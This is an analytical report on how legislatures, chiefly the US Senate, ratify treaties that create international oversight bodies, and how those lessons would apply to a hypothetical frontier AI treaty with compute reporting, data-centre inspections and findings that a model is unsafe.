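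The statute would not require a two-thirds vote in the Senate in any of these cases, since an act of Congress is enough. But when the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that further agreements limiting American forces in a militarily significant way must be treaties. That declaration did not change the statute.

### Whether the routes are interchangeable

The Constitution describes how to make treaties but does not define which agreements must be treaties. Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued in 1994 that the WTO agreement was important enough to need the Senate's two-thirds vote, because the framers had deliberately made treaties hard to approve. In his view, the two-thirds rule would offer no protection if presidents could always choose an ordinary law instead. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that the country had settled the issue in the 1940s, when presidents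 and both houses came to accept congressional-executive agreements as a full alternative to treaties.

The Clinton administration relied on a narrower argument, set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether Uruguay Round Agreements Required Ratification as a Treaty* (1994). The opinion argued that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and that both branches had used that power for decades to approve trade agreements. The office, which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, expressly declined to say that the two routes were interchangeable, and accepted that some agreements may have to be treaties. It also noted that Tribe's own 1988 textbook had called the alternative route "coextensive with the treaty power".

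Days before the Senate vote, Tribe told senators that the administration's arguments were "powerful and plausible". This fell short of agreement, though Dole called it a reversal, and the following year Tribe published a long article against Ackerman and Golove. The Supreme Court has never resolved the dispute. In 2001 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the North American trade agreement of 1993 should have been a treaty, holding that this was a political question.

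Later scholars have looked beyond trade. John Yoo contends that an ordinary law can replace a treaty only where Congress already has power to legislate, so agreements on other subjects still need two-thirds of the Senate. Oona Hathaway argues that presidents should use congressional-executive agreements for most purposes, because both houses take part and can pass any necessary domestic law along with the agreement. Congress was late in passing the law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, which supports her point about domestic law.

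Practice does not fully match either theory. Congress has used the alternative well outside trade, as with the WHO resolution and the 1972 missile agreement, but presidents have continued to send most major arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties. The alternative also requires the Senate's approval, so senators who think an agreement should be a treaty can vote against the bill for that reason alone, and 41 of them can usually prevent a vote.

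## Which features go with ratification

An international body's powers alone have not decided whether legislatures approve it.

### Thirteen decisions compared

The table covers decisions in the United States unless it names another country. "Opposition leaders" means leading politicians from a rival party. A dash means the feature had no visible part in the decision. Vote counts list the treaty's supporters first.

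| Treaty | Inspection at home | Binding decisions | Veto or guaranteed seat | Security exemption | Industry support | Opposition leaders in favour | Side payment | Rivals bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1920 | No | Few | Both | No | – | No | – | Some | Failed, 49–35 |
| UN Charter, 1945 | No | Yes | Both | Through the veto | – | Yes | – | Yes | Approved, 89–2 |
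| European Defence Community, France, 1954 | Licences for arms makers | Yes | Seat | Overseas forces | – | Divided | – | Some | Failed, 264–319 |
| IAEA Statute, 1957 | No | Amendments | Seat | Not needed | – | Yes | – | Partly | Approved, 67–19 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and Japan, 1974–76 | Yes | Few | No | No | After changes | Divided | – | Partly | Approved |
| World Trade Organization, 1994 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Promised review commission | Some | Approved, 76–24 |
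| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Yes | On inspections | Can block amendments | Managed access | Yes | Yes, late | Probably | Some | Approved, 74–26 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | Yes | On inspections | Can block amendments | Managed access | – | No | – | Yes | Failed, 48–51 |
| Rome Statute, France, 1999–2000 | Limited | Yes | No | Seven-year opt-out | – | Yes | – | Some | Approved |
| IAEA Additional Protocol, 2004 | Yes | Few | Seat | Yes | – | Yes | – | Some | Approved |
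| New START, 2010 | Yes | No | Veto | Covered warheads | – | Some | $85 billion for nuclear facilities | Russia only | Approved, 71–26 |
| Law of the Sea, 1994–2012 | No | On mining | Seat | Yes | Yes | Divided | – | Yes | No floor vote |
| Disability convention, 2012 | No | No | No | – | – | Few | – | – | Failed, 61–38 |

Legislatures approved four of the five treaties that clearly let outsiders inspect domestic sites, and four of the other eight. These cases give little support to the view that inspections prevent ratification. They also don't show that inspections help, since 13 cases are far too few and governments had usually negotiated protections before the vote.

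Most of the other features appear both in agreements that passed and in ones that failed. The United States rejected the League, which normally gave it a veto, and joined the WTO, which took one away. Oil companies supported the Law of the Sea convention as firmly as chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the United States ratified only the second. The test ban failed even though it had the best answer to the complaint about rivals, which was that it could not take effect without them.

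Support from opposition leaders fits the results best. All six treaties that clearly had it won approval, and the three that had little or none failed. A leader's endorsement can bring in other votes, but leaders also endorse treaties that their colleagues already find acceptable, so their support partly reflects votes the treaty already had.

### Chemical weapons and disability rights

In the clearest contrast, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends foreign inspectors into American factories, but rejected the disability convention, whose committee can only make recommendations. Much else about the two votes was similar. Presidents Clinton and Obama were both Democrats who had recently won re-election. Bob Dole endorsed both treaties, and the Senate had drafted a long list of protective terms for each. The disability convention also needed fewer Republican votes.

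| | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Disability, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 67 of 100 | 66 of 99 |
| Democrats and allied independents in favour | 45 | 53 |
| Republican votes needed | 22 of 55 | 13 of 46 |
| Republican votes won | 29 (53 per cent) | 8 (17 per cent) |

If Republicans had supported the chemical treaty in 1997 at the rate they supported the disability convention in 2012, it would have received about 55 votes and failed. At their 1997 rate of support, the disability convention would have received about 77 votes and passed easily. Explaining the different outcomes therefore means explaining why Republicans voted as they did.

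One explanation is that senators had more to lose by rejecting the chemical treaty. Staying out would have restricted American exports from a fixed date, whereas rejecting the disability convention did not close any market to American companies.

Senators also settled the protective terms of the two treaties differently. Clinton's officials negotiated the 28 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention with Jesse Helms and Trent Lott, who could then tell other Republicans that they had won concessions. The disability convention's terms addressed many of its critics' fears, but no comparable Republican leader had negotiated them and then vouched for the result.

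Republican senators were also more conservative as a group by 2012, and many had promised to oppose holding any treaty vote until the new Congress met. The fears that homeschooling groups raised were more personal than the fear that a chemical company would lose trade secrets.

The comparison is enough to reject the claims that senators will always refuse intrusive inspections and that they will accept any body that can only advise. It cannot show how many votes came from the trade penalty, the bargaining or the change in the party, because all three helped the chemical treaty.

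### What delays a treaty in Washington

Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015) covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States signed and that required the Senate's consent. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, on average 1.8 years after signing. The Senate then took an average of two years, and about a quarter of the 352 never completed the process.

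Kelley and Pevehouse used survival models, which estimate how much each factor lengthens or shortens a wait. Unlike an average of completed cases, these models can include treaties that are still pending.

| Factor | Stage it delays | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| President's party holds more seats in Congress (one standard deviation) | Sending the treaty to the Senate | Nearly 25 per cent longer, or a year |
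| Foreign Relations Committee chairman is more conservative (one standard deviation) | Senate approval | Nearly 40 per cent longer, or two years |
| No presidential election that year | Senate approval | About 40 per cent longer, or six years |
| Treaty needs implementing legislation | Senate approval | About 40 per cent longer, or six years |
| Treaty concerns human rights instead of the environment | Senate approval | More than 15 years longer |

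Kelley and Pevehouse generally based their estimates in years on a human rights treaty under a Republican president, a combination that moves slowly, so the percentages are a better guide to other treaties.

The finding about the president's party is surprising, because a president with more allies in Congress should find treaties easier to pass. Kelley and Pevehouse explain it by opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a politician could do with the same time. Presidents with large majorities can pass domestic laws that voters care about, so they put off treaties. Senate leaders make a similar calculation about debating time, which a few determined opponents can use up even if they cannot win the vote. For example, as a senator Obama urged President Bush to submit the WHO's tobacco convention to the Senate, but six years into his own presidency he had not submitted it.

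This theory helps explain why the Law of the Sea convention stalled before 2012 even though more than two-thirds of senators sometimes supported it. It explains the two votes just compared less well. The chemical treaty needed a new law and the disability convention did not, so under the theory the disability convention should have been approved faster, but it failed. Kelley and Pevehouse do not claim that time is the only obstacle, and human rights treaties are the slowest group in their data.

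A more serious limit for anyone designing an oversight body is that the study sorted treaties by subject rather than by the powers of the institutions they created. Its models therefore cannot show whether inspectors or binding decisions delay ratification. Its statistical analysis also stops in 2008.

### Sceptical senators

Other research focuses on who opposes treaties. Kelley and Pevehouse cite DeLaet and Scott, who link conservatism to opposition to arms treaties; Auerswald and Maltzman, who link it to adding reservations; and Krutz and Peake, who found that conservative committee chairmen delay treaties. The survival models, which estimate the president's decision and the Senate's separately, support Krutz and Peake's finding.

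Party matters independently of ideology. *Everything Old Is New Again* (Fordham and Flynn 2022) uses logit models to estimate how each changed the probability of a yes vote in Congress over more than a century. In November 1919, the Senate held 14 votes on Lodge's reservations to the League. More than 90 per cent of Republicans voted in favour on 12 of the 14, and Democratic support was below 15 per cent on 12 of the 14. Progressive Republicans, though well to the left of their colleagues on economic questions, voted no differently from the rest of the party.

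The same article contains an unusually direct test of whether legislators object to an international body itself. The House voted on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993 and on joining the WTO in 1994. Mostly the same representatives voted both times, and both agreements lowered trade barriers, but the WTO had broader rules and more members. Conservative Republicans strongly supported NAFTA, yet they were nearly as likely as liberal Democrats to oppose the WTO. Some said in the debate that it would erode American sovereignty.

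This suggests that the sovereignty objection can change votes even among people who like a treaty's purpose. But the two agreements also differed in other ways. The WTO, the stronger institution, lost some conservative votes but gained votes elsewhere, and it won more votes in the House overall, 288 compared with 234.

Fordham and Flynn also examined who sponsored 292 bills against the United Nations between 1973 and 2018. They estimated that a very conservative House Republican had a 41 per cent chance of sponsoring at least one during a two-year Congress under Nixon, Ford and the elder Bush, 59 per cent under Reagan, the younger Bush and Trump, and 71 per cent under Democratic presidents. Sponsoring a bill takes little effort and carries little risk, so these figures measure attitudes better than they predict votes on a treaty. They still suggest that Republicans oppose the same institution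 more when a Democrat is president.

*Brakeman or booster?*, a newer article, covers only arms control. It uses qualitative comparative analysis on 24 American treaty decisions between 1963 and 2021. In this method, the researcher records whether each condition was present in each case, then looks for combinations that regularly lead to the same result. The analysis found that strong groups of conservative sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War. The method suits a small sample and can find causes that work only in combination, but it cannot measure how many votes a treaty loses because of each one.

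### What an endorsement costs

A president who favours disarmament has a particular difficulty in persuading sceptics. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), explain it with a model in which each politician's satisfaction with military spending is

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the country spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first part of the formula is what is left for other uses. The second is the country's share of some international benefit, such as influence, multiplied by g, the value the politician puts on that benefit. The value of g is higher for hawks than for doves.

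Suppose both countries spend 20 per cent, and the rival promises to cut to 10 per cent. If the rival broke its promise, a dove with a g of 0.4 would still prefer to cut to about 8 per cent, while a hawk with a g of 0.8 would prefer to stay at 20 per cent. Senators who know less than the president about the rival therefore learn little from a dovish president's assurance that it will comply, because he might want the treaty even if it won't.

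A hawkish senator with access to the same information can solve this problem. He would not endorse a dangerous treaty in return for a small concession, so other senators can infer something about the rival from his support. The president can win him over with a side payment, such as money for weapons that the treaty does not cover. In the model, the endorsement remains believable even if everyone knows about the payment, as long as the senator is hawkish enough.

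Kreps and colleagues then compare two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow. Nixon easily won approval for the 1972 agreements. Carter nearly reached a bargain for the next one, SALT II, by offering higher defence spending, but a series of crises made senators trust the Soviet Union less and want too much in return for their support. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty passed by 95 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *108th Congress > Senate > Vote 43*, while Obama needed a large modernisation programme to win approval for New START.

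The pattern fits the theory, but four cases are too few to prove it, and the agreements also differed in content. Bush's treaty, for example, had no inspection system of its own, so senators had less to examine. Kyl voted against New START even after bargaining for the money, which shows that meeting a sceptic's demand may not secure his vote.

Timing may have helped New START too. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that waiting until after the midterm elections gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support it. The disability convention also came to a vote shortly after an election, two years later, and failed, so this timing does not guarantee ratification. Public attention to New START was low, with 83 per cent of Americans saying in a December 2010 Pew survey that they had heard little or nothing about it.

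### Whether demanding treaties lose members

The Rome Statute is a better test of how countries respond to a demanding treaty than evidence from the United States alone, because nearly 200 governments could ratify the same text and none could attach reservations to it.

Between 1998 and 2007, democracies without a recent civil war ratified the statute at about 12 times the rate of non-democracies without one, after allowing for factors such as the size of their armed forces. These democracies had little to fear from the court. Non-democracies that had fought a civil war in the 1990s ratified at nearly three times the rate of peaceful ones, although their leaders were among the most likely to face charges. Democracies with a recent civil war ratified least, at just over a third of the rate of peaceful non-democracies.

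One explanation for the middle group is that a government with weak courts cannot easily convince its opponents that it will stop committing atrocities. Exposing its own leaders to prosecution makes the promise more believable. Countries with continuing civil wars did not show the same pattern, which suggests that governments did not join only to use the court against rebels, since that motive should have made them keen to join during a war. The evidence about motives is indirect because many of these governments ratified with hardly any public debate, and some may have expected to avoid prosecution.

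Countries that needed a constitutional amendment to ratify did so at roughly 40 per cent of the rate of other countries. France and Germany amended their constitutions, but many other governments that needed to do so delayed or did not join.

Research on environmental treaties also suggests that strong institutions need not drive countries away. In a 2013 analysis of more than 200 global agreements, the political scientist Thomas Bernauer and three colleagues found that countries were less likely to join those with more specific obligations, but that monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. Offers of assistance and dispute settlement procedures increased membership. Environmental monitors rarely enter sites that hold military or commercial secrets, so these findings may not apply to more intrusive inspections.

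Nearly every country has nonetheless joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections, while the Council of Europe's milder AI convention has one ratification. The chemical treaty has had decades longer to attract members, but it also penalises countries that stay out. Weakening a treaty removes some reasons to refuse it, but countries still need a reason to ratify.

A count of members can also hide the most important failure, which is an oversight body that cannot do its job. The nuclear test ban treaty has far more parties than New START ever had, but its inspectors cannot work until nine particular countries ratify it.

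### Votes that never took place

Almost all these comparisons share a selection problem, because the treaties that reach a vote are not a random sample. The Senate's low rejection rate also reflects the many routine agreements between two countries that it considers. Kelley and Pevehouse found that 88 per cent of the bilateral treaties presidents submitted between 1967 and 2011 concerned consulates, property or copyright, taxes, investment or extradition. The Senate often approves several such treaties at once. Among the multilateral treaties in their sample, about one in four failed to complete the process, and only a few of those had lost a recorded vote.

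Resistance can remove or change a treaty at several points before a vote:

- Negotiators weaken the text, as they did when American officials insisted on non-binding targets in the Paris climate agreement.
- The president signs but does not submit the treaty. In 1995 Helms and 26 other senators urged Clinton not to send them the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and he never did.
- The president uses another kind of agreement or a political commitment.
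- Senate leaders leave the treaty off the calendar, as happened with the Law of the Sea convention.

Recorded votes therefore understate resistance, and they can also hide the effect of a particular feature. Suppose including inspections loses a treaty ten votes, and presidents submit only treaties they expect to pass. A treaty with inspections will then reach the floor only if something else, such as industry support, has made up for those ten votes. Someone comparing the recorded votes would wrongly conclude that inspections make no difference. This may be one reason inspections look so harmless in the 13 cases.

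The few defeats are also unusual, because supporters rarely call a vote they know they will lose. Many defeats therefore follow a mistake. In 1999 Democrats did not know how many opponents of the test ban Kyl had found. In 2012 John Kerry expected the disability convention to pass quickly because it was less controversial than the Law of the Sea convention.

Scholars disagree about how much the expected Senate vote influences presidents' choice between treaties and executive agreements. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that in his first three years Obama used treaties far less than earlier presidents but made executive agreements at a similar rate. This is consistent with avoiding the Senate, though a president can also submit few treaties because he has other priorities.

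Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, gives a different reason for seeking Senate approval. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and effort, so a president who tries it shows other governments that the country intends to comply. If so, presidents disproportionately send the Senate the treaties they especially want partners to trust.

Habit may matter more than either calculation. Hathaway (2008) contrasts the Law of the Sea convention, which a small group of senators had held up for over a decade, with trade agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama that needed only simple majorities. Kelley and Pevehouse say that American officials usually settle an agreement's legal form when negotiations begin, and that presidents do not simply switch it later to make approval easier. This would reduce one source of bias, but presidents could still refuse to submit a treaty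 and negotiators could still weaken it.

Statistical corrections can account for selection only at the stages they cover. Kelley and Pevehouse added each treaty's estimated chance of reaching the Senate to their model of Senate approval, and it made no significant difference. But their sample included only signed treaties, so this check could not account for proposals that negotiators had abandoned or weakened before signing.

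Which choices reach a vote also affects what legislators believe. Fordham and Flynn argue that for much of the period after 1945, congressional leaders kept important choices about international institutions off the agenda. Between 1946 and the end of the Cold War, the Senate voted on an international court's jurisdiction only in 1985. Conservative members therefore rarely faced the consequences of opposing such bodies and had little reason to change their minds.

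### Which features predict approval

The number of conservative sceptics in the Senate is the best-supported predictor, because researchers found its influence using several methods and over long periods. The ideology of the Foreign Relations Committee's chairman and the need for implementing legislation also predict delay. None of these predictors is a power of the oversight body, though drafters can reduce the amount of new law a treaty requires.

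Support from opposition leaders predicts approval in the 13 cases, and it probably also helps cause it. Vandenberg helped negotiate the UN Charter before anyone knew how the Senate would vote, so his support cannot have been only a response to the Charter's popularity. Late endorsements such as Dole's in 1997 are harder to interpret.

Successful treaties have included security exemptions, vetoes and guaranteed seats, but these features have not reliably produced success. A particular government may still need them before it will ratify. West Germany and Japan waited for better inspection terms before they ratified, and the United States accepted the Additional Protocol with an exclusion that its own officials control. These protections removed a reason to refuse, which was enough where the government already wanted to join.

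Industry support is difficult to separate from the harm of staying out. Exporters wanted both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the WTO, and both agreements affected their access to foreign markets. Companies also supported the Law of the Sea treaty, but delay did them little immediate harm, and the treaty stalled. This comparison suggests that the harm of staying out matters more than a company's endorsement, although the Law of the Sea treaty also went before a different Senate.

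The value of side payments is similarly uncertain, because presidents offer them when a treaty is in trouble. Bush needed none to win 95 votes in 2003, while Obama promised $85 billion and won 71 for New START. The lower count doesn't show that the money lost votes, because New START might have failed without it.

No study described here isolates how many votes a treaty loses because of the powers it gives an international body. That would require treaties that differ only in those powers and go before the same legislature under the same president. The votes on NAFTA and the WTO come closest. Both agreements lost conservative votes to the sovereignty objection but were still approved.

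## How the objections would apply to a frontier AI treaty

How legislators receive a frontier AI treaty will depend on the powers in its text. Suppose a treaty creates an agency that does more than certify states, but cannot forbid training outright as the agency in MIRI's draft could. It has three powers:

- Developers report, through their governments, every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The agency's council can change this threshold by a two-thirds vote.
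- Inspectors make routine visits to declared data centres and developers, and can carry out challenge inspections elsewhere.
- The council can declare a model unsafe by a two-thirds vote. Members must then stop anyone in their territory from releasing or using it until the developer fixes the problem.

The United States and China have permanent seats on the council but no veto. The reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the one in a 2023 American executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. At full rated speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take almost four months to reach it, so only developers with very large clusters would have to report.

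### Later decisions in American law

A fixed threshold would soon be out of date. But if the council can change it, other governments could extend the duties of American companies without a new vote in Congress. Senators had a similar fear in 1957, that other members would amend the IAEA's Statute.

American courts may already limit this power. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered decisions that governments made under the Montreal Protocol after the United States had ratified it. The protocol phased out methyl bromide, a pesticide, but let the parties permit production for critical uses at annual meetings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency's exemptions for 2005 violated the parties' unanimous decisions and were therefore unlawful.

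In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the court held that the treaty parties' decisions were not "law" that the Environmental Protection Agency had to follow. If they were, the judges reasoned, Congress might have unconstitutionally handed lawmaking to an international body, or let governments change a treaty without the Senate. Judge Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was "precise and limited". A 2017 case note with the same title as the case treats the constitutional reasoning as dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts. The case therefore leaves open whether Congress could expressly make an international body's future decisions binding in domestic law.

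Unless Congress did so, an American developer could probably ignore a lower threshold, or a finding that its model was unsafe, until an American regulator acted. The United States might still be in breach of the treaty. Senators would probably make this protection explicit by adding a condition that no council decision takes effect in the United States until a federal regulator adopts it. The condition would delay enforcement, and a dangerous model can do harm or spread while officials review it. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the regulator suspend a model for, say, 30 days during its review.

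### Inspecting data centres

Congress could copy the chemical weapons law and have the government obtain an administrative warrant when an owner refuses a routine inspection. If an owner refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal warrant. That requires evidence of a crime, so Congress would first have to make it a crime to hide a large training run.

Consent is also more complicated in a data centre than in a chemical plant. One company may own the building, another may rent the chips to train a model, and a third may keep its customers' records on the same machines. The owner can let inspectors into the building but may have no right to show them a tenant's files, so the law would have to establish whose consent counts.

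Waiting for a warrant could also do more damage to an AI inspection than to a chemical one, because staff can stop a training run in seconds and delete its records, whereas traces of a chemical agent can survive cleaning. Inspectors could reduce this risk by leaving equipment in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to catch anyone adding, removing or modifying them. It also proposes joint monitoring of everything that passes through a data centre's gates, citing the START nuclear treaties as a precedent, and estimates that this could be ready within two years. An American court might find a permanent foreign camera harder to justify than an occasional visit, so opponents would have a stronger constitutional case than they had against chemical inspections.

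Senators would probably also insist that inspectors visit only the largest clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends this limit, and suggests that inspectors could check a random sample of chips for tampering with remote monitoring devices. The limit would weaken oversight only slightly while frontier training needs thousands of chips in one place, but much more if developers learned to spread a training run across many small sites.

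### Model weights and classified work

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would take their recipes. AI companies have more to lose, because an inspector who copied a model's weights (the numbers a developer sets through training) would have the finished product.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Banned agents and their ingredients | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Large training runs and dangerous abilities |
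| Physical evidence | Residues in equipment | Radioactive particles, missing material | Chips and power use, which do not reveal the task |
| What a thief could take | A recipe, which still needs a plant | Plant designs, or material that is dangerous to move | A file that works on any suitable computer |
| How quickly the rules may go out of date | Over years or decades | Over years or decades | Possibly within months |

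Inspectors can count chips or check a report of a training run without the weights, but they need access to a model to judge whether it is unsafe. Developers could keep the weights on their own computers and let inspectors send the model questions. The United States would probably insist on this arrangement, but inspectors might miss dangers that appear only when someone can retrain a model or examine its internal workings. They could run deeper tests in a secure room at the company with no outside network connection, but the risk of someone stealing the weights would be higher.

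Foreign testers would also need an exemption from the export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that one of those models broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A detailed record of how a model broke in would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The United States might therefore share only summaries of such tests, which other members would have to take on trust.

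Classified work is the hardest problem, because the same company, and sometimes the same building, may serve ordinary customers and the armed forces. The Senate would almost certainly demand a national security exclusion like the one for nuclear inspections. That exclusion did little harm because the United States is legally allowed to have nuclear weapons. But under an AI treaty, a government could move a forbidden training run into the excluded area, and switching chips from commercial to military work may take only minutes.

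Inspectors could monitor an excluded area from outside. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a missile treaty under which inspectors could not enter former production sites but weighed and scanned vehicles leaving them. At a data centre, they could measure electricity, heat and network traffic. These measurements can show that a cluster is busy but may not show what it is computing. If verification cannot give enough assurance, MIRI's agreement would have members switch the chips off, which armed forces would be unlikely to accept.

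A limit on the number of chips in excluded areas would be a more realistic compromise, though governments would still reveal roughly how much computing power their armed forces have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, concludes that countries will probably accept openness in proportion to the risk they perceive. If senators come to fear the models more than they fear foreign inspectors, they may agree to a narrower exclusion.

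### Declaring an American model unsafe

The agency would judge models rather than try individuals, so the closest precedent is a WTO ruling that a member's policy breaks the rules. A finding against an American model could still take a valuable product off the market in every member state. Countries on the council with their own AI companies would have a commercial reason to vote for such a finding.

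The obvious protection for the United States is a veto, but China would want one too. Each country could then protect its own developers, and the agency could block releases only by companies from states without a veto. Another option is to make the agency's findings advisory and require the developer's home government to publish a reasoned reply by a deadline. The agency could no longer stop a release, but other governments would learn about the danger and could ban the model from their own markets. This would weaken oversight less than a veto, which could suppress the agency's warning as well as its ban.

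### State AI laws

Congress can regulate frontier developers, as it does chemical companies, under its ordinary power over commerce, without relying on *Missouri v. Holland*. The more practical question is whether the treaty would override state AI laws. If the treaty set only minimum standards, a state could usually impose stricter ones, though a state law requiring companies to publish test results might conflict with the treaty's confidentiality rules.

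Politicians have reason to let states regulate AI. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). In a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16 per cent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

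A clause preserving stricter state laws would therefore probably win votes while hardly affecting the agency's work. But it might lose some support from developers, because a single national rule is one of the main benefits the federal government could offer them in return for inspections.

### Whether a rival would comply

American senators would mostly be asking about China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, so that a government that evaded one might be caught by another. Some methods check declared sites. For example, inspectors could question a company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Others look for hidden sites:

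- Satellites can take ordinary and infrared images of suspected data centres.
- Suppliers' records can show who bought the equipment.
- Inspectors can compare a building with its plans to find concealed rooms.
- Whistleblowers can report training that a developer has split among small clusters, which satellites might miss.

A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would draw roughly 15 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site could plausibly use. Tracking chips from the factory would therefore give better evidence than monitoring power use alone, but Chinese chipmakers would have to cooperate as well as American ones.

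Informants have exposed important violations before. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. But Soviet scientists had kept that programme hidden for years, and a hidden AI project could finish in less time than that, so a treaty could not rely on someone coming forward in time.

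Some supporters think AI gives governments less reason to cheat than nuclear weapons did. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too. This argument works only if leaders believe their own developers would lose control. A leader who thinks his developers can manage the risk would still expect to gain a lot by cheating.

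The Senate could require China to ratify before the United States is bound, and require the president to certify Chinese compliance every year. The first condition would let China block American participation. The second would cause few problems while the evidence of compliance was clear, but if it became unclear, Washington could be forced to choose between leaving the treaty and tolerating doubt about China's compliance. Senators might also want a right to leave at short notice, which would give other members less time to respond if a government quit to start a forbidden training run.

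### What AI developers have accepted

In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Their proposal, which the Carnegie Endowment discussed, came close to this hypothetical treaty. The leading companies' chief executives have recently put more emphasis on slowing down and on American regulation.

In September 2026 Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman backed a slower pace, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026). An evaluator with that much access could see more than most treaty inspectors would need to, so Anthropic evidently thinks it can manage the risk to its secrets.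 But under a voluntary arrangement a company can choose its evaluators and later withdraw, whereas a treaty would oblige it to admit people it had not chosen.

Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reports that Amodei also told CBS News the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China did not honour a slowdown. A binding treaty with inspections could address that worry better than a voluntary slowdown. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development.

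These statements are weaker than the support chemical companies gave the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those companies had hosted trial inspections and stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out. AI companies could learn what the rules would mean for them through trial inspections of data centres, but they would have a comparable reason to lobby for the treaty only if it also gave them a market benefit.

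### Polls on an international agreement

Pollsters have not tested this combination of reporting, foreign inspectors and findings against models, but several have asked related questions. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) covered a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should work with other countries. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reported a survey about trust by the research organisation RAND.

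| Poll | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | Should the US work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it? | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | 74 per cent in favour (Democrats 77, Republicans 75) |
| AI Policy Institute | Support or oppose coordinating with allies on AI standards | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 55 per cent support, 26 oppose (Democrats 55 in support, Republicans 49) |
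| Fox News | Should the US coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently? | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | 51 per cent coordinate, 49 act independently |
| Sargent and colleagues | As AI becomes more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate" it? | 2,000 adults, March–April 2025 | "None of the above" came first; multinational and public-private partnerships led the other options |

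The table shortens the poll questions, and the differences in their wording matter. The weapons poll gave respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides, and named a UN agency with enforcement powers, yet three-quarters of Republicans approved. The Fox News question offered independence as the alternative, and about six in ten Republicans chose it. Support for coordination with allies is also little evidence of support for a treaty with China. The RAND question was about who should run AI systems, a much larger role than inspecting them.

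Concern about China can work for or against a treaty. In the RAND survey, people who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to trust the US government or private companies. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men feared American rules would leave China unrestrained, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Because this was message testing and not a national poll, it is better evidence of an argument that might persuade conservatives than of how many would agree.

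Support for slowing AI is broader than support for any particular international body. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted development to slow, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A treaty could satisfy both wishes if it restrained both countries, but would satisfy neither if China evaded it.

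### The president and the Senate arithmetic

The president's position matters before any Senate vote count, because only he can negotiate, submit and ratify the treaty. Trump opposes slowing AI development. In September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Common Dreams. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would direct the United States to pursue agreements against superintelligence, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Trump could veto the bill, and even if Congress overrode him, it could not easily make him conclude an agreement.

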